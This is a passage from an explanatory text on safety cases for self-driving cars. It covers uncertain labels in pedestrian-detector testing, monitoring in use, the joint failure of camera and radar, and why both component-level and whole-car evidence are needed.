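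The fourth claim can pass or fail depending on how testers treat undecided labels. In the earlier example with 1,000 objects, the miss rate was 1% without the undecided objects, which meets the 4% limit, but could be as high as 5.2% with them, which does not. Checking later frames lowered that maximum to 2.6%, or 25 misses among 956 people. Allowing for chance in a test of this size raises it to about 3.6% at 95% confidence, so the claim holds once the later frames are used.

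The staged tests for the fifth claim need no annotators. Testers can measure whether the car slows for both dummies and posts, and how often it stops for a post. However, these tests cover only the shapes and positions that the testers thought of.

Monitoring can show that the test data no longer match conditions on the road. Suppose reviewers label 400 objects from cars in use at dusk and cannot settle 25% of them, compared with 16% in the test data. Chance alone would almost never produce such a difference. The town may have dimmed its street lights, or a new type of scooter may have become popular. The manufacturer would need new recordings in either case, and for the scooter it would also need a new rule in the labelling guide. After adding a rule, it would have to relabel the test data and repeat the test.

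### Can evidence about the whole car be enough?

If the goal is to avoid collisions, a manufacturer could base its safety argument on the car's behaviour alone. People can usually agree whether a car hit someone, even when they cannot agree how to label a shape in an image. Other sensors may make up for the camera's mistakes, and software can avoid solid objects without knowing their class. Regulators have moved some way in this direction. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

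The main difficulty is that serious collisions are rare, so confirming a very low rate from driving alone can take more than a billion hours, as the discussion of testing showed. A software update could then make much of that evidence out of date. Tests of the detector are much quicker to repeat.

A safety argument that relies on several sensors also needs evidence of how often they fail together. Suppose the camera's detector fails to report a person in the car's path once in 1,000 hours. If radar misses one in 10,000 of the people the camera missed, both fail together once in 10 million hours. But if the camera mostly misses small, half-hidden people at dusk, radar might miss one in 100 of them, and both would fail together once in 100,000 hours. Finding out which figure is right requires testing the radar on people the camera missed, many of whom will have had undecided labels in the camera's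 images.

Evidence about components is also needed to fix problems. Abrecht and colleagues point out that the same poor output can have different causes, which need different remedies. If a car passes too close to a wheelchair user, the near miss alone does not show whether the remedy is a better camera, a clearer labelling guide or a different prediction of her path.

Component tests cannot establish that a car is safe, because the harm from a wrong label depends on how the rest of the car responds to it. Abrecht and colleagues also hold that a component's safety has to be argued as part of the whole system. The University of York publishes guidance for both levels. AMLAS covers machine-learning components, and *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole system.

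The stronger position is therefore that a safety case needs evidence about both the detector and the whole car, but that with evidence about the whole car, the manufacturer can make more modest claims about the detector. For the dark shape, it can claim that the detector reports a solid object and does not rule out a person, often enough for the car to slow down in time. It doesn't have to claim that the detector labels every person correctly, because nobody could check that for the dark shape.
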